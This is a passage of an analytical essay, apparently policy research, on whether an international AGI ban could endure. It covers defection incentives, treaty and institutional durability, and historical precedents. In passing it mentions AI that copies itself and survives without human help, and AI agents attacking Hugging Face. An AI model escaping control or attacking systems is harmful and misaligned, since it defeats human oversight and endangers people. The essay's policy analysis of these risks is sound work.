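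Governments have restricted research before, with mixed results. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that the United States used until 1996 to hold back private work on cryptography. But academics had published the central ideas of modern cryptography in the 1970s, and strong encryption software spread around the world before the rules changed. AI research is more like cryptography than bomb design, because most of what a violator would need to know is already public and no rare material is involved.

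A secret government programme would be harder to rule out. Researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and states that keep foreigners out of their military data centres would probably keep them out of classified laboratories too. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett says a government might struggle to recruit top researchers unnoticed because there are so few of them. But he adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research.

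### What nobody could undo

*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett considers four of them reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. He rates six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. The other five he considers almost impossible to reverse:

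- continued algorithmic progress
- new approaches that need much less training computation, or that gain capability by running a model for longer
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it
- the release or theft of such a model
- the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. The first may be a little too pessimistic, because people can lose the practical knowledge behind a method if nobody uses it for decades, though the published papers would remain.

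Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do great harm directly, could substantially help to develop a model that could, or could be modified to do either. An AI that can automate AI research therefore counts even if it couldn't hurt anyone by itself. He thinks developers would have an especially strong incentive to build this kind of AI because its danger would be less obvious.

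Training such a model would weaken a ban even if its owner agreed to delete it. Developers make many copies on many chips during training, and the files for the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of just a few can run it. Inspectors would then have to watch what people did with small clusters, including ones that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered.

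A hidden copy could also help its owner find better algorithms, so research effort would no longer depend on how many scientists were willing to break the law. By Barnett's earlier count, eight H100s were enough for about half of the improvements he studied, and the draft allows 16. The owner would have to divide those chips between running the AI and testing its ideas, so progress might be slow.

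Barnett assumed in *The Closing Window* that the models of the time were not yet dangerous in this sense, but the laboratories' own reports suggest that models were getting closer. Cunningham and colleagues collected several signs of this in September 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding AI for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. In an April comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's staff also reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate.

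Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI was already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. They roughly calculated that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Even if they accepted the fourfold claim from Anthropic's staff, the gain since early 2025 was only about 9% per point. They expect this figure to rise and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

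Barnett's threshold is much lower than that. A model would meet it merely by giving substantial help with AI research, and the laboratories say their models already help a great deal. If any model from late 2026 qualifies, a ban adopted in 2027 would have to control AI use as well as training from the first day. Barnett warns that nobody can currently measure whether a model meets the threshold, so governments might find out only after copies of it existed.

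## Whether states would gain by breaking the agreement

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more governments could break a ban, but whether they would want to depends on what they expect to gain and whether they trust other governments to comply.

### One government's decision

Set the value of complying at zero. A government that starts a secret AGI project faces three possible outcomes. Other countries may stop it in time, with probability q, and it then pays a penalty P, a negative number that might stand for sanctions or bombed data centres. If nobody stops it, the project may succeed safely, which is worth W, or end in a catastrophe that costs L. Write r for the chance of catastrophe the government believes in. It complies if

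qP + (1 − q)[(1 − r)W − rL] < 0

Suppose, for illustration, that W is 100, L is 1,000 and P is −20. If nobody could detect the project, the government would comply only if it estimated r to be above about 9%. If others had an even chance of stopping it, the threshold would fall only to about 7%, because the penalty is small compared with the prize.

The ratio of L to W matters much more. A government that considers catastrophe 100 times as bad as success is good will comply at a risk of 1%, even without inspectors. One that considers the two equally large will defect at any risk below 50%. With a penalty as heavy as P = −100, a 50% chance of getting caught would deter even a government that saw almost no danger in the technology.

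*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same threshold for the case without detection. Above it, two rival governments are in a stag hunt, a game in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. A treaty then depends more on assuring each government that the other will hold back than on punishing violations.

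Complying has a value of zero only if a government expects everyone else to comply. If it believes a rival will build AGI anyway, staying out won't protect it from the catastrophe, so the risk r gives it little reason to hold back. This may be why fear of AI hasn't stopped the people building it. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and both run companies that develop advanced AI.

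Rulers may also have personal reasons to risk breaking the agreement. A commenter on the post points out that superintelligence could let people live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. An elderly dictator might therefore consider W very large.

### What the models assume

The best-known model of an AI race does not include a ban. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that differ in capability and can each move faster by neglecting safety. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five if capability varies as much as safety can, every team considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If two teams know each other's capability, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a close race tempts both to neglect safety.

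No team in this model can decline to build AI, so the model can't show whether a moratorium would hold. But it suggests that the race after a moratorium collapsed could be very dangerous, and that inspections could make it more so by showing each side how close the other is to building advanced AI.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also leaves out the option of stopping. In its model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to build AGI. Both see the same risks. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds those risks. If the risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, which it finds could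 make cooperation on non-proliferation possible.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let states pause in their model and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds. If catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, a state does better to pause as long as its rival pauses. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, the state does better to pause even while its rival races. Between the two thresholds, a state does better to match its rival, so its choice depends on whether it trusts the rival to pause. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

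*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has seven co-authors, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. The paper's model favors a moratorium more than it first appears to, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the race later, safely. An indefinite ban would rule out that win, so states would have less reason to stay in it. Roussel and colleagues also expect that in a longer game, a state would pause only until the gain from further safety fell below the gain from getting ahead of its rival.

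### How a successful pause could undermine itself

Most supporters of a moratorium want scientists to use the time to make AI safer. If the scientists succeed, r falls, and breaking the agreement becomes more attractive. In the example, the required chance of stopping a violator rises like this:

| Believed risk of catastrophe (r) | Expected gain if nobody stops the project | Chance of stopping it needed, penalty of 20 | Chance of stopping it needed, penalty of 100 |
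|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | None | None |
| 5% | 45 | 69% | 31% |
| 2% | 78 | 80% | 44% |
| 1% | 89 | 82% | 47% |

Suppose r starts at 20% and research halves it every ten years. For the first 11 years, no government would gain by defecting, even without inspectors. By year 20, inspectors would have to stop more than two-thirds of secret projects to deter anyone, unless the penalty increased.

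The world would presumably not lift the ban at that point, because a 5% chance of killing everyone is still appalling. If the exit condition required r to fall below 0.1%, then for about 65 years AI would be safe enough to tempt a government to break the ban but still too dangerous to legalise. A stricter exit condition would lengthen this period.

However, the r in the formula is the risk from a secret, hurried project, and safety research might not reduce that much. Safe methods could require years of testing and a large expert staff, and a violator would be tempted to do without both. Research could also show that AI is more dangerous than governments had thought, which would raise r.

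Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about safety research, that requiring it can make an agreement last longer. In this model, two powers, one six months behind the other, pause and pay for monitoring. Both keep accumulating chips during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up secretly falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. This gives the leader less time to react, so deterring a breakout takes more monitoring. By month 19, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If the agreement also commits both powers to the same verified safety research, it can last until month 25.

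Gan gets this result by assuming that the shared research lowers the risk only while both powers comply. But a violator would surely keep much of what it had learned. In Gan's example, the research cuts the risk under cooperation by 32%. If the same cut applied to the risks of breaking out and of racing, the required reaction time under Gan's formulas would be 12.6 months. The leader has only 12 months on the first day, so the agreement could never start. Safety research that a violator can't take with it, perhaps because it depends on jointly run facilities, would therefore do more to preserve a ban than research published in papers.

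Gan also varies the chance that full-speed development causes a catastrophe. At 75%, the agreement can't hold for the first six months, because restarting the race would be too dangerous to be a credible threat. It can then hold until month 10. At 25%, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

These dates rest on invented values, and Gan doesn't offer them as forecasts. They also assume that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, so a ban that halted chip production would postpone them. But the finding about deterrence is worrying for anyone who wants AGI never to exist. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time is enough to make starting one not worth the risk, but a government that started one anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding.

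### Making compliance worth more

Governments could also offset a falling r by rewarding compliance, in addition to using inspectors and penalties. Suppose each member expects a share of a safe AGI that the world will one day build together, and values that share today at 50. With no detection, the risk needed to keep a member in the agreement drops from about 9% to 4.5%. MIRI's draft could work this way, since it ends in an international project. But the promise of a share gives governments a reason to comply only if they expect the ban to end, so a permanent ban couldn't offer this reward.

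Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply. His main example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. An AI treaty could likewise let only members buy advanced chips. Losing access to them would matter a great deal to most countries, but much less to one that could make its own.

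In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir doubts that a pause could work like this. He thinks it would fail as soon as one side suspected the other of defecting. He prefers restraints that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force. These would probably last longer than a pause, but they wouldn't prevent AGI.

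The type of enforcement also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an agreement based only on verification may look less stable, because its members could defect more suddenly. Chips built to refuse forbidden work would at least give the other members more time to respond to a defection.

### One defector is enough

Open defection adds to the risk from secret projects. If ten governments could build AGI, and each had an independent 0.2% chance per year of defecting, openly or in secret, the ban would have about a 2% chance of failing each year. It would have a 37% chance of lasting 50 years and a 14% chance of lasting a century.

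The number of capable actors would grow beyond ten as costs fell. If it doubled every 20 years and each newcomer was as likely to comply as each of the first ten, the chance of the agreement lasting 50 years would drop to about 7%. Some newcomers would be companies or private groups, which might be harder to threaten than governments. As with Matthew Barnett's tax havens, each actor that complied would increase what another could gain by breaking the agreement.

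The governments' decisions wouldn't be independent. If the same rumour tempted several governments at once, their defections would cluster in a few years, and the ban would fail less often than the calculation implies, because it can only fail once however many governments break it. But one government's preparations could frighten others into starting their own, which would raise the 0.2%.

### Whether any informed government would defect

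Yudkowsky and Soares think fear can keep states in an agreement. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, they write that no country would race ahead if it understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own leaders. They note that even North Korea hasn't used its nuclear weapons, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war.

If r is close to 100%, they're right, and no realistic prize would make defection worthwhile. They say that people who expect defection are imagining a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They reject those odds but concede that some government might accept them. In the example above, a 5% risk is low enough to make defection worthwhile, so their argument requires every capable government's estimate of the risk to be at least fairly near their own.

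Experts disagree about r. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. So roughly half of these well-informed researchers put the chance below 10%, which is close to the threshold in the example. The surveys didn't cover secret government projects, but they suggest that ignorance doesn't explain all the disagreement. Politicians differ at least as much, and the American president wants to encourage superintelligence.

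An agreement among several governments depends on even the most optimistic one staying in. If each of ten governments had an independent 5% chance of concluding that r was low enough to make defection worthwhile, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. Encouraging safety results during a pause would give all ten more reason to reach that conclusion.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if the major powers believed their survival was at stake, they could tell an optimistic government that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might require military force, or even war. The MIRI Technical Governance Team likewise compares its draft agreement to a defensive military coalition. Such a coalition could deter a small country even if that country saw no danger in AI. Its threats would be far less convincing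 to the United States or China, because the coalition would have lost its strongest member and would face a nuclear war with it.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

States might also hold each other back without an agreement. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety's director Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power would sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI, so none would try very hard. Cyberattacks might be enough, but a state could also bomb a data centre.

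This kind of deterrence doesn't depend on a shared fear of AI. A state that considers AGI perfectly safe still has a reason to sabotage its rival's project, because a safe AGI would give the rival power over that state. Improving safety therefore wouldn't weaken the threat of sabotage and might strengthen it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that an arrangement based on mutual sabotage would be stable. States would have to be able to see into each other's projects and damage them easily. Both are probably possible while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to keep out thieves while still letting rival states spy on the projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. They see sabotage as at best a temporary measure, and hope states would use the time it gave them to negotiate a verified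 halt.

The threat of sabotage would probably slow AI development more reliably than it would stop it. A saboteur has to recognise the dangerous project before it finishes, and developers who expected an attack would spread their chips out or put them underground. If it became possible to train an AGI on a small hidden cluster, sabotage would fail for the same reason as inspections, because nobody could find the cluster.

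### What enforcement has done for the nuclear treaty

Governments have tried to enforce a ban against unwilling states before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

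North Korea did join the treaty, in 1985, but announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, which the treaty permits on three months' notice. It tested a bomb in 2006, and years of severe sanctions haven't made it give up its arsenal. The United States had considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994 but negotiated instead, knowing that a war could devastate Seoul. In terms of the compliance condition, the threat of war against South Korea kept both q and the penalty low enough for North Korea to go ahead.

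Iran was still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israel and then the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike as a precedent for enforcing an AI ban. Early estimates of how far the American strike set Iran back ranged from a few months to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attacks therefore caused some delay but also reduced what outsiders could see, and a government enforcing a permanent AI ban might have to repeat such attacks indefinitely.

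Both cases involved fairly weak countries. Nobody has used force to make the five recognised nuclear powers disarm, although the treaty obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. An AI ban would have to restrain the strongest countries first.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can't agree on how to respond to violations. Their review conference in May 2026 ended after four weeks without a final document, the third failure in a row. The last success was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Geo News reported that negotiators had already removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme from the draft. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran, while Jiji Press mentions differences over disarmament.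 The treaty remains in force, although Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found in November that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record on membership is much better than its conferences suggest. Of the 44 countries that must ratify the test-ban treaty, 36 are neither recognised nuclear powers nor among the three that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 56 years, only North Korea has left and built a bomb, a chance of roughly 1 in 2,000 per country per year. If ten countries could build AGI and each were as reliable as those 36, a ban would have about a 0.5% chance of failing each year and a 61% chance of lasting a century. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years "might well be enough". The ban would have a 67% chance of lasting that long, or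 20% if the yearly risk were 2%.

That is probably too optimistic for AI, partly because it rests on a single defection. Countries such as Germany and Japan could also go without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them with its own, whereas under a ban on AGI, no ally would have an AGI to defend them with.

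## Whether a prohibition survives a change of generations

Even if no government wants to defect when a ban begins, other people will eventually be in charge. A legislator who votes for a ban at age 40 in 2027 would turn 93 in 2080, and by then nearly everyone enforcing it would have inherited it. No moratorium on AI has lasted even one generation, but researchers have measured how long international organisations, constitutions and treaty commitments last.

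### How long institutions last

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. Governments had replaced or merged 101, dissolved 58 and let 48 lapse through inactivity. Most of the rest expired with their founding treaties or ended in unknown ways.

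The death rate varied widely with events. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations died, compared with 5% in the 1980s. Multiplying the survival rates for the ten decades from the 1910s to the 2000s gives an organisation about a 16% chance of lasting the century, equivalent to a yearly failure risk of about 1.8%. If a merger or a successor counts as survival, the yearly risk falls to about 1% and the chance of lasting a century rises to 37%.

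A worldwide AI ban might do better than this average because of its membership. Organisations with many members died less often, and European regional bodies were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. But the ban's subject, security, would count against it. Security organisations had the highest death rates when those replaced by a successor were counted as surviving, and governments tended not to replace them. Of the 47 organisations that existed just before the First World War, the war ended both of the security bodies but only two of the 19 technical ones. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, is still working because every country needs its letters delivered and no country gains much power over another by delivering them. An AI ban would require its members to give up a possible source of enormous power.

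An organisation's survival is also weak evidence that it still does its job. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni dates the death of the League of Nations to 1946, seven years after it failed to prevent a world war. United Nations University (2026) notes that organisations usually survive when a member withdraws, though they are more likely to die if founding members leave. An AI ban might keep its secretariat, its budget and most of its members after a founder had left and built AGI.

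Constitutions have shorter lives. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half last more than 19 years. If the risk were constant, that would mean about 3.6% a year and a 2.6% chance of reaching a century. The sample begins in 1789, and The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached 100. (Many of the others were too young to have had the chance.)

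This probably exaggerates the danger to a ban, because a new constitution doesn't usually cancel a country's treaties. Russia, for example, took over the Soviet Union's arms-control commitments in 1991. Ginsburg and Melton attribute the long life of Norway's 1814 constitution to how easily Norwegians can amend it. Flexibility would help an AI ban less, because the ban would have failed if governments amended it to permit AGI, whereas Norway's constitution can change almost completely and still count as having survived.

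Treaty membership is much more stable. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period had lost a member. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, withdrawals were 0.5% to 1.3% of all ratifications up to that point, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year. At 0.2% a year, a ban that depended on ten governments would lose one of them about every 50 years.

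Some of these withdrawals were only administrative, because governments often leave an old treaty when they ratify a revised version. But Helfer's count leaves out governments that stayed in a treaty and broke it. Leaving an arms-control treaty can also be quite easy. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States or the Soviet Union to withdraw if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States withdrew in 2002.

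Older treaties were more likely to have lost members, and 14% of those concluded between 1945 and 1949 had done so. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life", but a constant yearly risk would produce the same pattern, because older treaties had had more time to lose members.

### Bans that governments reversed

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, because sonic booms frightened people and broke windows. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban and set a noise limit instead, saying that engineers had learned to make supersonic aircraft much quieter. Keeping the ban had required little sacrifice for most of those 52 years, because Concorde could still cross the Atlantic, and after it retired in 2003 no airline had a supersonic aircraft to fly. The pressure for repeal grew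 as American start-ups came closer to building one.

Several European countries have reconsidered nuclear power. A 2003 Belgian law prohibited new reactors and scheduled the closure of existing ones. Parliament repealed it by a large majority in May 2025. Ministers cited the need for low-carbon electricity and energy security, which had become more urgent after Russia invaded Ukraine. Denmark, which had excluded nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985, announced a study of new reactor types the same month. Swiss voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017, and the government has since proposed lifting it. Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 to allow new reactors, although voters had rejected nuclear power twice.

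The pressure doesn't always succeed. Australia has prohibited nuclear power stations since the late 1990s, and the opposition promised to build seven if it won the May 2025 election. It lost heavily, though voters had many other reasons for their choice.

The landmine treaty of 1997 took effect in 1999, and no country withdrew for 26 years. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were withdrawing, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. The treaty requires a withdrawing country to explain its reasons in full, and all five cited the military threat from Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

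Five departures from about 150 members over 26 years is roughly 0.13% a year, close to Helfer's figures. But that average would have been a poor guide for anyone relying on the treaty in 2025, because all five countries are neighbours of Russia and responded to the same war. An AI ban could have a similarly good record for decades and then lose several members in a few months, particularly if a powerful country outside it seemed to be preparing for war.

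These reversals all happened while the generation that adopted the prohibitions was still alive. Many of the Belgians who voted for repeal could remember Chernobyl, and Finland and Poland had joined the landmine treaty only in 2012. The governments said that technology had improved or that their needs had changed, and both would probably happen during a century without AGI.

### Bans that have lasted

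The whaling moratorium began as a temporary measure. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catches at zero from the 1985–86 season and promised to review the decision by 1990. In 1994 its members accepted a scientific method for calculating how many whales people could catch without endangering the population, but they never used it. By then many of them objected to killing whales at all. When Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling in 2018, they rejected it by 41 votes to 27.

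So a moratorium adopted to avert a danger, the loss of whale populations, became something closer to a moral prohibition. It has lasted 40 years, though there have been defectors throughout. Norway, which was exempt because it had lodged an objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left in 1992 and helped other pro-whaling countries set up a rival body, as Helfer recounts. Iceland rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that let it start whaling again. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

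These countries kill far fewer whales than the tens of thousands killed each year in the 1960s, so the moratorium has done most of what its supporters wanted. It also survived Iceland's ten-year absence. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations tend to survive the departure of a regional power, which often returns after reforms. An AI ban couldn't recover in this way if a power built AGI while it was out.

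The ban on mining in Antarctica has a cleaner record. Governments agreed to it in 1991, it took effect in 1998, and no country is known to have mined there since. The ban has no expiry date, though it is commonly believed to end in 2048. From that year, any country with full voting rights can request a conference to review it, but the ban can't be lifted unless binding rules on mining are in force. However, if a change adopted at the conference hasn't taken effect within three years, any member can give notice and leave.

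The ban on mining in Antarctica is one of the hardest prohibitions to undo. The drafters of an AI ban could copy the procedure for lifting it, but not the lack of temptation to break it. Ice up to several kilometres thick covers nearly all of the continent, and companies can get the same minerals far more cheaply elsewhere, so nobody has yet expected to make a fortune by breaking the ban.

The abolition of slavery is a better example of restraint where people could profit from breaking the rule. In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world, and today no government openly defends it. The moral objection grew stronger over two centuries, and few people expect a future parliament to reconsider. Still, the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. A ban on AGI would have to prevent every violation, and a moral rule can fail to do that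 even when it is almost universal.

### Whether Japan gave up the gun

People who think humanity can give up a powerful technology often cite Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using thousands of them. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the country then returned to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted who could make guns and required licences for them, and Japan fought no large war with guns for more than two centuries.

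Historians have objected to most of this story. Japan never banned guns completely, and its regional lords kept stocks of them. The historian David Howell has described how common guns were in farming villages, where people used them to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. Gunmaking stagnated largely because there was little demand for better weapons once the civil wars had ended and no foreign army was threatening to invade.

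When American warships arrived in 1853, the foreign threat outweighed two centuries of habit, and the Japanese hurried to buy and make modern firearms. A worldwide AI ban would have no countries outside it, but its members would still be rivals, whereas the shoguns had already subdued their rivals within Japan.

### How a commitment could fade

The people who fought for a ban would remember why, and some would have worked in AI laboratories or seen AI agents attack Hugging Face in 2026. Their grandchildren would know of the danger from books, and might find the fears of the 2020s as remote as most people now find those of the 1950s.

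A successful ban would also prevent people from finding out whether it had been necessary, because nobody could show that an AGI that was never built would have killed everyone. Vaccination has a milder version of this problem, since parents who have never seen a child with measles may worry more about the vaccine than about the disease. But measles still breaks out somewhere every year, and doctors can point to the outbreaks. The harms of an AI ban would be much easier to notice than its benefits, because people would keep dying of diseases that an AGI might have cured.

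Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, tested how long communities act on the memory of a flood. They studied 1,293 settlements founded in what is now the Czech Republic over nine centuries that included seven extreme floods. They compared how high above the nearest stream or river people settled in the 25 years before each flood and in the generations after it. In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground. In the next 25 years, they settled at about the same height as before the flood. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory depends on living witnesses.

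Their evidence for this is mixed. Settlements also moved uphill in the comparison area outside the Vltava river region, and by considerably more than inside it, so something other than the memory of local floods may have been involved. The share of new settlements inside the flood zones didn't differ significantly before and after floods. In the Vltava region, settlements founded after floods also stood higher in later centuries. This might mean that some of the memory passed down, or only that settlers were moving into hillier country.

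Fanta and colleagues also accept that people may have remembered the floods and settled by the river anyway, because they needed water every day and a great flood came once in several generations. For an AI ban, this seems more worrying than forgetting. Schools and museums can remind people of a danger, but a generation that understood the danger might still decide that advanced AI was worth the risk.

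The villagers had only spoken warnings against building near the river, with no law or map of the flood zone. An AI ban would have a written treaty, inspectors and a full record of the arguments, so it should last longer. But the villagers' grandparents had seen a flood, while the people who ban AI may not have seen the disaster they fear. Fanta and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need to experience a danger repeatedly, preferably every year, to remember it properly. Support for a ban might therefore last longer if the AI that remained legal kept causing small but frightening accidents than if it became safe and reliable.

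### What surveys show about the nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars think this is partly because of a taboo. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested whether ordinary Americans share that taboo. They asked people to imagine a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Different groups read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or conventional bombing that would kill 100,000.

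Just over 59% said they would support a president who ordered the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. A smaller share, almost half, preferred the deadlier strike to an invasion, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. In another version, the United States could end the war by negotiation if it let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual leader. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that more than 40% still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians.

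Later studies suggest that these results weren't unique to Americans. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found in 2022 that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also approve of nuclear strikes in some circumstances. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes a Russian survey experiment, which found that public willingness to use nuclear weapons against NATO countries had stayed stable despite the invasion of Ukraine and the threats that went with it.

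None of this shows that the taboo is dying out with the people who remember Hiroshima. Stanford News (2017) reports that older people were more likely to support a strike. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, while 56% thought them justified in a 2015 Pew Research Center poll. Sagan and Valentino's results suggest that such polls can overstate the change, because they don't ask people to choose between foreign civilians and their own soldiers.

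Survey respondents face no consequences for approving of an imaginary strike, and presidents and generals, who would have to order a real one, may think differently. Leaders have gone 81 years without using the bomb in war, although their voters might have forgiven them. A norm can therefore last a long time with fairly shallow public support, at least if the other side can retaliate. But the surveys are also a reason for caution about polls that show large majorities for banning superintelligence. Respondents to those polls aren't told that their country is losing a war and that an AGI might save 20,000 of its soldiers.

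### How a ban could grow stronger with age

There are also good reasons to expect a prohibition to become more durable with age. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni summarises several theories of why institutions persist. Governments find it easier to keep an agreement than to negotiate a new one, and the agreement becomes more valuable as they learn to use it and adapt their laws to it. Officials look for new work to justify their jobs when the old work is done. Over time, people also come to accept the rules as normal and stop asking whether to have them.

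An AI ban would gain supporters of this kind. Thousands of inspectors would owe their careers to it. Companies that sold the permitted systems would fear competition from much better ones, and so would workers whose jobs an AGI could do. People born under the ban would never have had an AGI and might not miss it, just as few people today feel deprived because nobody mines Antarctica.

The statistics on organisations seem to support this. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that organisations are most likely to die in their first three decades, and that the risk is lower for those that reach about 50 years. Constitutions show some of the same pattern. Ginsburg said in an Illinois News Bureau article, "There is a lot of infant mortality." Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, only 18 survived both world wars, which implies a yearly risk of about 3%. Fourteen of those 18 were still operating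 in 2015, which implies a yearly risk of less than 0.4% since 1945.

If that risk stayed the same, an organisation would have about a 70% chance of lasting another century and a 3% chance of lasting another thousand years. The improvement might also be due more to the absence of a world war since 1945 than to the organisations' age. Age did not appear to protect the organisations in the First World War, when those that died were about as old on average as those that survived.

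The death rate among organisations can also fall with age because the fragile ones die first, even if none grows stronger. Suppose that half of all new organisations are fragile, with a 5% chance of dying each year, the other half are sturdy, with a 0.5% chance, and these chances never change. In the first year the average risk is 2.75%. After 50 years only 8% of the fragile ones are left, compared with 78% of the sturdy ones, so the average risk among the survivors has dropped to 0.9%.

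This matters for a permanent ban because its yearly risk of failure must keep falling towards zero. In the example, the average risk falls to 0.5% and stays there. We can't tell from the historical data whether organisations grow stronger with age or the weak ones fail early, and very few organisations are old enough to show what happens after the first century.

The cases suggest that bans sometimes get stronger, as the whaling moratorium did among countries that had no whalers. There is better evidence that a new need or threat can overturn an old commitment within a few years. The whaling moratorium survived Japan's departure, and the landmine treaty has so far survived the loss of its members on Russia's border. But a ban on AGI would need every country capable of building it to keep resisting such pressures.

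### The institutions that AGI could preserve

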